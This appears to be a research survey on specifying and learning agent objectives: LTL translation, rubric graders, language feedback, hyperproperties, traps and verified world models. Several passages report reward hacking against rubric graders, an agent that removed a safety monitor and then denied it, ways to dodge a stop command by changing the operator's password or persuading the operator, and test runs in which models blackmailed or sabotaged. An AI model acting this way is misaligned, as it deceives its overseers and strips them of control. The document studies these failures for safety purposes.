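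The two theorems are compatible because one is about an exact comparison and the other about an approximation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the designer has found that the best value lies between 0.499 and 0.501. If it is 0.5003, a more precise calculation will eventually show that it exceeds the threshold. If it is exactly 0.5, no approximation will settle the question, and the designer can't tell which case applies. A PAC learner avoids this problem because it can stop as soon as its error is below ε.

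Without random endings, even a rough approximation was impossible for the blind robot, because its success could depend on an arbitrarily long list of actions. If each call has a 1% chance of ending the run, the robot has only about a 0.004% chance of completing a list of 1,000 actions, so very long lists hardly affect the best value.

With single exits, PAC learning is efficient, and the designer only needs an upper bound K on the expected length of a run. If the estimated probabilities are off by a total of at most η, the values are off by at most 2ηK²r, where r is the largest reward for one step. For K = 20 and r = 1, the values are accurate to within 0.1 if η is at most 0.000125. A linear program then finds the best policy for the estimated environment in polynomial time.

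### Recursive Q-learning

An ordinary Q-learner would need a table entry for every possible stack. Recursive Q-learning replaces the stack with a list of exit values, one for each exit of the current component. An exit's value is the total reward the robot can expect after leaving through it. If two stacks give the same exit values, the robot should act the same way under both.

When the robot calls a component, the learner lists its current estimates for each possible return and uses them as the exit values inside the component. When the robot leaves, the learner goes back to the previous list. Only the differences between exit values affect which action is best, so the learner subtracts the lowest value from each. If "intact" is worth 10 and "damaged" is worth 4, it stores 6 and 0, as it would for 106 and 100. With a single exit, the list is always 0, and an ordinary table of positions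 and actions is enough.

Hahn and colleagues prove convergence in two cases, provided that every policy ends its runs and the learner tries every action infinitely often in each situation:

| Exits | Moves | Is the threshold question decidable? | Does Recursive Q-learning converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | random | yes | yes |
| Several | deterministic | yes | yes, if each update replaces the old estimate |
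| Several | random | no | no general guarantee |

The battery demand usually belongs in the last row, because it needs an exit for each location and the robot's wheels may slip. If runs have a fixed maximum length, the manager can instead write out the charge levels as memory states and use ordinary Q-learning, which does converge.

Hahn and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In one, a program can run a computing job whole at a cost of 8, or first split it into three parts at a cost of 0.5. Each part can run on a fast server, which costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4, or on a reliable one, which costs 1.5 and may be interrupted. The best policy splits the job and uses the reliable server, at an expected cost of about 5.34. Recursive Q-learning soon found this policy, while ordinary Q-learning kept oscillating around a worse one.

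Another task combined a 3 × 3 grid with a rule that no finite automaton can check. The agent had to reach the centre with an even-length sequence of moves that reads the same forwards and backwards. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of the left column can go left into the wall, right to the centre, right to the far column and left back to the centre. The automaton for this rule has to guess when the sequence reaches its midpoint, so the agent makes the guess with an extra action. A neural-network version of Recursive Q-learning learned the best policy, and a standard deep Q-network did not.

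In all these comparisons, the ordinary learner treated calls and returns like any other moves and had no information about the stack. The experiments therefore show that the exit values give the learner information it needs, but they don't show whether exit values work better than letting it see the top few symbols on the stack.

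## Specify the task in natural language

The manager's fifth demand, "be considerate to the staff", has no fixed formal meaning, so none of the theorems so far applies to it. The same is true of most demands in plain English, including those in the published documents that govern deployed language models. An interpreter first has to turn the sentence into an objective. It may be a translator that writes a formula, a grader that scores what the robot did, or a learner that infers what people want from their comments.

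Computer scientists have proved theorems for all three cases, but none of these is a theorem about natural language. Each takes a fixed interpreter as given:

| Interpreter | Its output | What is proved for a fixed interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | a formula | whatever is proved for that formula |
| Grader | a score for each run | a limit on the loss if the scores are nearly right for every policy |
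| Reader of comments | the hypotheses that fit the comments | a limit on regret if the right hypothesis fits best on average |

Only experiments can show how well an interpreter captures what people mean, and their results hold for particular models and particular sentences.

### Translating English into a formula

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) turns natural language into LTL in three steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe conditions with placeholders, which might leave "never prop_1 while prop_2". Translation turns this skeleton into LTL, here G ¬(prop_1 ∧ prop_2). Grounding links each placeholder to a proposition that the robot can check. For instance, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock).

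On the warehouse sentences, the best translator got every skeleton right when the lifting was already correct. But with the best available component for each step, only 46.2% of the final formulas counted as correct. That figure may be too high, because it equals the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on one good and one bad example run, and a wrong formula can pass that test. In a separate test of grounding, no model correctly linked all the phrases in more than 13% of the warehouse sentences. The models were small and are now old, and a program generated the sentences from 43 templates.

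Real engineering documents can cause the opposite problem. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The language model GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas. One requirement was that in a certain mode, the output "will be set" to one of four computations. The engineers meant "eventually", but GPT-4o left out the F, so its formula required the output at once. Another requirement prescribed a calculation "unless" one of two events occurred. The reference formula uses "until", so the duty starts with the mode and lasts until one of the events. GPT-4o's formula imposed the duty only at steps where the mode was on and neither event was occurring. (The reference formula is debatable too. "Until" requires one of the events to happen eventually, which the sentence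 does not promise, so "weak until" would fit better.)

Ma and colleagues therefore have the model build a tree that shows how the parts of the sentence are nested, and fixed rules convert the tree into LTL. This raised accuracy to 88.4%. The tool can also draw the tree for an engineer to check.

Newer models do better without such help. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. All six models were always right about one requirement that the researchers had rated hard, which described retrying a failed call until one of several things happened. They did worst, at 17%, on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two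 conditions. A typical mistake has the same form as translating "visitors may enter except while the robot is lifting" as

G (¬lifting → allowed).

This formula permits entry when the robot is not lifting, but doesn't forbid entry when the robot is lifting. Most of the errors that Newcomb and Ochoa counted involved missing parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly worded propositions (29), or formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated (23). An overly weak formula is especially dangerous for training, because the robot can satisfy it while doing what the manager wanted to rule out.

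Automatic checks catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses Spot to test whether a formula can be satisfied and whether it excludes anything. Of its translator's formulas, 86% passed both tests, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. F wet would also pass both tests, though it sends the robot onto the wet floor. The 28% may understate the translator's quality, since an ambiguous sentence can have several reasonable readings and the reference contains only one. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that was strict in the same way.

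Asking a model several times helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, at least one of five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the model, but a manager who can't read LTL could not have picked it out. He can usually say whether a particular run is acceptable, though, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such judgments to narrow down the formulas. Its learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the user's answers so far, picks two of them, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one of the two and often many others.

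In their example, a robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the learner's best guess is a formula that requires only that a delivery happen at some point after each pickup. The learner asks about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which rules out that formula. An early hint in English from the user reduces the number of questions the learner needs to find the right formula from 20 to 16. In tests with a simulated user and 36 target formulas, the learner found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. In addition to ten initial runs, it needed an average of 6.2 questions to choose among up to 5.1 million candidates.

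Roy and Huang prove that the learner finds a formula equivalent to the target if the target is among the candidates, the learner makes all the comparisons, and every answer is correct. One wrong answer would eliminate the right formula. A final check on fresh random runs gives a PAC guarantee for the formula. If the formula misclassified more than 5% of such runs, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 90 of them all right. The method covers only formulas about finite runs, so it cannot find "visit both shelves forever".

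If the manager's sentence is translated correctly, he gets whatever guarantee the formula has. "Reach the dock" is no easier to learn in English than as the formula F dock, which is not PAC-learnable. If a formula is PAC-learnable, the risks of a wrong translation and an unlucky training run add up. With a translator that is right 83% of the time and a training failure probability of at most δ = 0.01, the robot is near-optimal for the task the manager meant with probability at least 0.82, provided his sentences are like those the translator was tested on.

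The difficulty with "be considerate" may lie in the propositions. Suppose the robot waits behind a worker in two runs, and the manager approves of the first but not the second, because the second worker was in a hurry. If no proposition records whether a worker is in a hurry, every formula is either true of both runs or false of both, so none can match the manager's judgments.

### Grading runs against a text

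A grader can take such details into account without a proposition for each. It is usually a large language model that reads the record of a run, together with the manager's sentence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The sentence is often replaced by a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. If the grader decides that sₖ is 1 when criterion k is met and 0 otherwise, the score is

(w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

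If a fixed grader reads at most the first H steps, the score depends only on those steps. The score is then a continuous and computable objective, so it is PAC-learnable by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, even for a rubric about how considerate the agent is. The guarantee applies only to the grader's score, which may not reflect the agent's actual behavior.

How much the manager loses by this depends on the grader's errors. Let V(π) be the average score that he would give to the runs of policy π, and let G(π) be the average grade. Suppose that G(π) and V(π) differ by at most η for every policy. If π̂ is the policy with the highest grade and π* is the one that the manager would score highest, then

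V(π̂) ≥ G(π̂) − η ≥ G(π*) − η ≥ V(π*) − 2η.

The first and last steps use the limit on the grader's error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher grade than π̂. A learner that finds only an ε-optimal policy for the grade loses at most another ε. The bound cannot be improved, because with η = 0.05 the grader may give 0.75 to both a policy worth 0.7 and one worth 0.8, and the learner may return the worse one.

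The condition "for every policy" is difficult to meet. A designer normally measures the grader's error on runs he already has, from people or from an untrained robot. But the loss depends on how much the grader overrates π̂ and how much it underrates π*. Training selects π̂ for its high grade, and a policy can get a high grade by being overrated. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the grader's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The policy with the highest grade will then be overrated by about 0.16 on average. If the grader gives higher grades for apologies, the robot may learn to block the aisle and apologise constantly.

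Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this effect in 2023 with graders trained on examples. After a certain point, further training against such a grader lowered the scores from a more reliable grader, according to *RubricArmor* (2026).

For rubrics, the most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. One grader was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models graded answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and measured what share of this credit, by weight, all three panel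 members rejected:

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader had looked much better before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, only about 10% of the grader's judgements were credits that the panel's majority rejected. That figure is not directly comparable with the error rate for new credits, because it covers all judgements. But a designer who had seen only the 10% would not have expected most new credits to eventually be wrong. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

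Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed content the answer never stated, or accepted something that was only roughly on topic.

A better grader doesn't correct flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

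The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving things out. Longer answers meet more criteria of the first kind. Manna and Pnueli warned about the reverse mistake, a specification made up of prohibitions, which a robot can satisfy by doing nothing. A rubric for being considerate that rewards greetings and offers of help also needs criteria such as "does not interrupt people who are busy". Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. The panel members are models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

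The grader's error η therefore has two parts. If the grader is within η₁ of a perfect application of the rubric, and the rubric is within η₂ of what the manager wants, then η is at most η₁ + η₂, and a better grader reduces only η₁.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at every training step. If the criteria have equal weights and the number omitted is fixed, each answer's average reward stays the same, so the method may slow the exploitation of single criteria but cannot supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* repairs defective rubrics before training starts.

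Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability the same model assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. This gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a designer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end.

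The manager can also check the finished policy himself. If he scores several hundred fresh runs, their average will very likely be close to V(π̂), however bad the grader was. He would then know how good the policy is, but not whether a much better one exists. He can't use the same runs to choose between many policies, because he would again tend to pick policies that scored well by luck.

### Learning from comments

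The manager could tell the robot what was wrong with a run instead of only scoring it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2026) proves that this can save an exponential number of trials. Suppose the robot has to put each of 20 parcels on the left or the right side of a rack, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible arrangements is acceptable. If the manager only says "wrong", each attempt rules out one arrangement, so the robot may need about a million attempts. If he names the misplaced parcels, its second attempt will be right.

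In their model, the learner repeatedly chooses an action a from a finite set and receives a comment o. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The environment has no states, so an action in the warehouse would be a complete plan. The model has three further parts:

- A hypothesis h is a text that describes the task completely, for example "parcel 1 goes left, parcel 2 goes right, …". It determines the reward r_h(a) of every action and how likely each comment is.
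- The reward mapping calculates r_h(a) from the text of h.
- The verifier gives a loss ℓ(a, o, h) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if comment o on action a is consistent with h.

If the manager says that parcel 3 is on the wrong side, the verifier penalises every hypothesis under which parcel 3 was correctly placed, but it does not judge whether the action was good.

How much the comments help depends on what they reveal about rewards. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension. Suppose h′ is true. For each earlier action aᵢ, let Dᵢ(h, h′) be the expected loss of h on the resulting comments, minus the lowest expected loss of any hypothesis. An action a is ε-dependent on a₁, …, aₙ if, for all h and h′,

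D₁(h, h′) + … + Dₙ(h, h′) ≤ ε² implies |r_h(a) − r_h′(a)| ≤ ε.

In other words, any two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the earlier comments also assign nearly the same reward to action a. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-dependent on the ones before it. It is the largest number of times in a row that an action's reward can still be in doubt after all the earlier comments. In the parcel example, it is 1 if the manager names the misplaced parcels, because a single comment then determines the reward of every arrangement.

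Xu and colleagues also calculate it for a task with L steps and k options at each step, where only one sequence is right. In the warehouse, this could be a route with six junctions and ten exits at each. Up to constant factors, the dimension is at most:

| The manager's comment | In general | Six junctions, ten exits |
|---|---|---|
| "That route is wrong." | kᴸ | 1,000,000 |
| "Your first mistake was at junction 3." | kL | 60 |
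| "At junction 3, take exit 4." | L | 6 |
| The whole correct route | 1 | 1 |

They prove that if comments distinguish hypotheses at least as well as rewards would, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding one for learning from rewards. Comments can also supply facts that samples cannot. In the lever environments, the robot may still not know which lever opens the dock door after a billion failed pulls, but a manager who knows the building can tell it. The finitary theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about learners that have only samples.

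Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss so far is close to the lowest. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them, which is the same optimism that Majumdar and colleagues use. Over T steps, its regret is at most about

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart to a certain precision. The average regret per step falls like 1/T^(1/4), so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. For some verifiers based on squared errors, a hundred times as many are enough. The general bound is loose for easy tasks. For the 20 parcels, it is worse than the trivial bound of 1 per step for about the first 12,500 steps, because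 it allows for noisy comments. Nor is a large d proof that a task is hard. If the manager simply states the best action, d may be infinite, yet the robot can just do what he says.

These results assume a great deal about the learner's ability to interpret comments. The learner must have the right hypothesis on its list and be able to calculate rewards from a hypothesis. The right hypothesis must also fit the comments on each action at least as well as any other on average. Occasional misreadings do no lasting harm if they average out, but systematic ones do. For example, if the staff are too polite to say that the robot is in their way, the hypothesis "they don't mind" will fit best, however many comments the robot hears.

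Small errors weaken the guarantee gradually. If the right hypothesis's expected loss is up to Δ above the minimum, the bound grows by an amount proportional to √Δ per step. If the calculated rewards are wrong by at most δ for every action and every hypothesis, it grows by about 2δ per step. The second result has the same cause as the 2η for graders, since the learner tends to choose actions whose rewards it overestimates. It also has the same weakness, because calculating the reward for "be considerate" means judging how considerate a plan is under a given description of what the staff want, which is again a grader's job, and HELiX searches for the plans with the highest scores.

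Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes several hypotheses and a best action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. This version collected more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it considered only one hypothesis at a time. The regret bound does not cover this version, because the model proposes only a few hypotheses and may miss the right one.

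## Specify aligned behaviour

Suppose the manager also puts a language model to work in the warehouse office, where it answers requests from the staff, orders stock and sends emails. "Behave well" is as vague an instruction for this agent as "be considerate" was for the robot. But it covers some narrower demands that have more precise versions:

| Demand | A precise version | Kind |
|---|---|---|
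| Never take a forbidden action | never run the command that deletes the backups | safety |
| Finish the task | eventually place the order | reachability |
| Remain correctable | halt one step after every stop command | safety |
| Be honest | never deny an action that is in the log | safety, with memory of the log |
| Treat people alike | give the same answer to the same request, whoever asks | compares trajectories |
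| Keep risk low | cause harm in at most one run in 1,000 | concerns the probabilities of all trajectories |

### What the precise versions leave out

Forbidden actions are easier to handle than the finitary theorem suggests. Its proof needs an outcome that depends on unknown probabilities. If the manager can recognise the action itself, a filter that blocks it satisfies the demand from the first step, without any samples. The theorem matters when he forbids an effect. A simple filter can't enforce "Never lose the backups", because many harmless-looking commands might have a small chance of filling the disk and corrupting the backups.

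The table's LTL formula for correctability is G (stop → X halted). An agent can satisfy it by making sure that nobody ever sends a stop command, for instance by changing the operator's password. The manager therefore also needs to specify that somebody can always send a stop command. LTL cannot express this requirement because, like the demand to keep options open that Skalse and Abate studied, it concerns what could happen. The branching-time logic CTL can express it as AG EF stop, which means that from every state that may occur, some continuation contains a stop command. But an agent can satisfy both formulas and still talk the operator out of stopping it, because the operator could still send the command. Ruling this out would require comparing what the operator did with what he would have done without the agent's influence.

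Some lies are easy to specify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The formula G (removed → G ¬denied) forbids any denial after the removal, and an automaton can check it with one bit of memory. But checking the agent's statements against n independent yes-or-no facts can take 2ⁿ memory states.

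However, an agent can say something false by mistake or use a true statement to mislead. Telling whether it is being honest requires knowing what it believed, and no proposition records that. Reading the agent's written reasoning helps, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Such monitors could allow the labelling function to include what the agent believes.

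A limit on the risk of harm applies to a policy as a whole, and Subramani and colleagues proved that no way of scoring single trajectories can reproduce such a limit. The manager can still test whether a finished agent meets it. If the agent caused harm in more than one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm in 2,995 independent runs would be below 5%. For a limit of one in a million, he would need about 3 million runs. These numbers hold however the agent works inside, provided that the test runs resemble real use and somebody notices any harm.

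### Demands that compare runs

Suppose that either Ana or Ben asks for a day off, with equal probability, and the agent grants or refuses the request. There are four possible trajectories. Always granting the request is fair, and so is always refusing it. A set of acceptable trajectories that allows both policies has to contain all four trajectories, so it also allows the unfair policy of granting Ana's request and refusing Ben's.

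Scoring trajectories between 0 and 1 doesn't help. The two fair policies together produce the same four trajectories as the two unfair ones, so the values of each pair add up to the same total. If both fair policies are optimal, both unfair ones must be too.

This has the same form as Abel and colleagues' example "always move in the same direction", which adding memory solved. Memory also works here if Ana and Ben both ask during the same run, because the state can include the agent's first answer. But if only Ana asks, memory can't include what the agent would have told Ben.

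Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such demands in 2008. An ordinary pass-or-fail objective is a set of acceptable trajectories. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of trajectories, so it judges everything that a system might do as a whole. HyperLTL, which Clarkson and others published in 2014, extends LTL with "for all trajectories" (∀) and "there is a trajectory" (∃). In HyperLTL, equal treatment becomes

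∀w ∀w′ ( answer(w) = answer(w′) W request(w) ≠ request(w′) ),

where "request" leaves out who is asking and W is "weak until". Any two runs must contain the same answers until the requests first differ. The formula is too strict for a language model that picks its words partly at random, since two runs may then differ by chance. For such an agent, the manager should instead require that Ana and Ben have nearly the same probability of getting the day off.

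An algorithm can decide whether a known system with finitely many states satisfies a HyperLTL formula. For the formula above, the algorithm runs two copies of the system side by side and checks an ordinary LTL formula on the pairs of states. A system with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs. Each switch between ∀ and ∃ in a formula can make the check exponentially harder.

Other questions about hyperproperties are undecidable. A designer might want to know whether any system could meet all his demands. Bernd Finkbeiner and Christopher Hahn proved in 2016 that an algorithm can always answer this if every ∃ comes before every ∀, but not for formulas in general. Privacy often needs the other order. For every run in which somebody files a confidential complaint, there must be a run without a complaint that looks the same to everyone else. Comparing probabilities also makes it harder to choose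 a policy. In 2020, Erika Ábrahám and colleagues showed that for a logic of such comparisons, the problem is undecidable in a known MDP if policies may use memory and randomness, but decidable if they may use neither.

*HypRL* (2025) introduces a method for learning policies from HyperLTL formulas when the transition probabilities are unknown. A formula that begins with ∀w ∃w′ requires every run w to have a matching run w′, so the method learns a policy that produces w′ in response to w. The reward is a measure of how robustly the runs satisfy the rest of the formula. The test tasks include the Post correspondence problem, a domino puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. As with SPECTRL, a policy can get a high average reward from near misses. No such method can offer a PAC guarantee for all of HyperLTL, because every LTL formula is also a HyperLTL formula about one trajectory, and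 no PAC guarantee is possible for all of LTL.

Testing equal treatment directly requires pairs of runs that differ only in who is asking. In a simulator, the designer can reset the environment and change only the asker's name. Records of real use allow only a rougher comparison. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to see how the values Claude expresses vary by model and language. But people who write in different languages may also ask about different things, so a difference in the averages does not by itself show unequal treatment.

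### Which assumptions survive outside a simulator

Almost all the guarantees so far rely on resetting the agent's environment, which becomes harder as the agent does more in the world. A designer can restart a conversation with a language model as often as he likes, but he cannot make someone forget an email that the agent has sent.

Assuming a minimum transition probability is even harder to defend. Suppose that one user in ten million would type a certain harmful prompt by chance. The prompt would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million test conversations. But an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Its probability then depends on what the attacker wants, and its past frequency no longer limits it. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists worst-case prompts among the reasons a model that does well in training may act unsafely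 elsewhere, along with a shift in the inputs, a misspecified reward signal and a failure of human oversight.

The environment may also change in response to the agent. Staff who learn that the agent approves any request marked "urgent" will mark more requests urgent. An MDP with fixed probabilities can describe this only if its states include what the staff have learned, which the agent cannot see.

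Time limits still work, because if every conversation ends after a fixed number of steps, "no harm in this conversation" is a finitary objective. The manager can also run many copies of the same agent, which makes 3,000 test runs easy. But he should not treat thousands of copies in real use as independent, because a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make them all fail.

### Traps

A trap is an action that does irreversible long-term damage. Traps make learning much harder, as a variant of the two lever environments shows. In this variant the levers always work and there are no resets, so the robot pulls one lever and ends up in the dock or the pit permanently. As before, it fails with probability at least one half in at least one of the two environments. If there were resets, the robot could tell which environment it was in after a single pull. Without them, more time doesn't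 help, so even convergence in the limit is impossible.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has made traps central to her "learning-theoretic agenda". *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AI safety* describes her approach as "desiderata-first", meaning that one starts with a precise criterion that would make any algorithm meeting it safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Kosoy's criteria are usually bounds on regret. She counts manipulation of the user, corruption of the reward signal and harmful self-modification as traps, so for her a theory of traps is a large part of a theory of AI risk.

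Her results are often about Bayesian regret, which is the agent's average shortfall over its prior, a list of possible environments with a probability for each. If the two lever environments are equally likely, the average shortfall is at least half of what an informed agent would get, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. One could settle for the policy that does best on average over the prior, but computing it is infeasible in general.

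Kosoy's alternative, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the agent occasionally hand an action over to an external advisor. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that most known regret bounds assume either episodes, which allow a fresh start, or an environment without traps. Kosoy's method needs neither assumption because the agent can turn to the advisor.

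Suppose the office agent has to close old accounts, some of which control the alarm system and cannot be restored. If closing a kind of account could be disastrous under any hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out, it lets the manager decide and watches what he does. If he closes the account, the agent learns that closing accounts of that kind is safe and can do it alone from then on. With finitely many hypotheses, it soon no longer needs to let the manager decide. If it does so 200 times in a million steps, the average loss per step from the delay is almost zero.

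The theorem requires that the advisor never walk into a trap and that he choose a best action with at least some minimum probability. These conditions are much weaker than expertise, since he may be slow and usually mediocre. But people do walk into traps, for example when they open a forged invoice, and an agent that learns from watching them will conclude that opening it is safe. A reader of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raised a similar objection to a later version of the scheme, which relies on people estimating their chances of success accurately. The reader suspected that this moves part of the alignment problem into the assumptions about people.

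The analysis also applies only when there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy has been working on the last restriction through infra-Bayesianism. In this approach, each hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

### A verified world model

A designer who cannot tolerate a single mistake could try to prove that the agent is safe before it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Skalse and Abate, defines a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper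 bound on the probability of a violation.

The best argument for this approach is that it avoids both the finitary theorem and traps, which depend on the environment being unknown. Within a finite world model the transition probabilities are known, so a verifier can calculate how likely a given finite-memory policy is to violate an omega-regular specification, even if the agent cannot see the state. (The undecidable problem was to find how well the best policy could do.) The calculation also covers rare events that would never come up in testing, provided they are in the model.

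A guarantee of this kind depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most d at every step, its probability of a violation within H steps is off by at most Hd. With d = 10⁻⁶ and H = 10,000, this is 0.01, so a verified risk of 0.001 might be as high as 0.011. There is no such bound over an unlimited number of steps, as the slippery hall showed for G ¬wet. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to overestimate what might happen, where feasible. This is safe, but it can rule out useful policies. For example, if any email might start a fire according to the model, only an agent that sends no emails counts as safe.

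Critics doubt that anyone can write such models and specifications for the most important risks. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while the threats from AI are in the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model rigorously. Someone would also have to check that the real machine still matches the model after years of use and repairs. A floor plan would not help with the office agent, because showing whether an email will mislead its reader would require a model of the reader.

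Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. This is a good answer for a robot that must stay off the wet floor or a controller that must keep a tank below a certain pressure, but a weak one for an agent that talks to people about anything, since it can cause harm through almost any part of the world.

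The verifier also poses a problem, because nobody can enumerate the behaviour of a large neural network. The designer can instead let the network propose actions and verify only a small program that blocks the unsafe ones. This works as long as the program can recognise an unsafe action from the world model, so the critics' objection applies here too.

Drawing on learning theory, Yang argues that a truly safe and aligned system requires objectives that formally reflect the user's intent, as well as guarantees that the system can learn them. He concedes that this may be too strict for tasks such as writing humorous text, or when being better than the average person is good enough, but he considers it essential for driving, healthcare and finance. However, those fields also have requirements that are hard to state formally. For example, a medical system has to calculate doses, which it can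 do with a formula, but it also has to break bad news, and no formula exists for that.

### Principles that the model interprets

AI companies mostly take the opposite approach and write principles in ordinary language for the model to interpret. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and show care. OpenAI says this is because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Constantin, most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and firm limits apply only where people need protection.

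This approach can at least state all six demands, including the ones that depend on what people would have wanted, but stating them does not guarantee that a model will meet them. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, that the model's behaviour might not always match it.

The text may also leave the required behaviour unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If every reasonable reading of a principle gives the same answer in an example, the example does not help a model choose between those readings, just as Roy and Huang's learner would gain nothing from a run on which its candidate formulas agree.

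The most informative experiments on whether models absorb such principles come from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of additional training (a token is a word or part of a word):

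| Additional training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice is the most surprising entry, because in that training data the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

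Kutasov and colleagues also found that good test results can be misleading. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. This violates a hyperproperty, and one could find the violation only by comparing runs.

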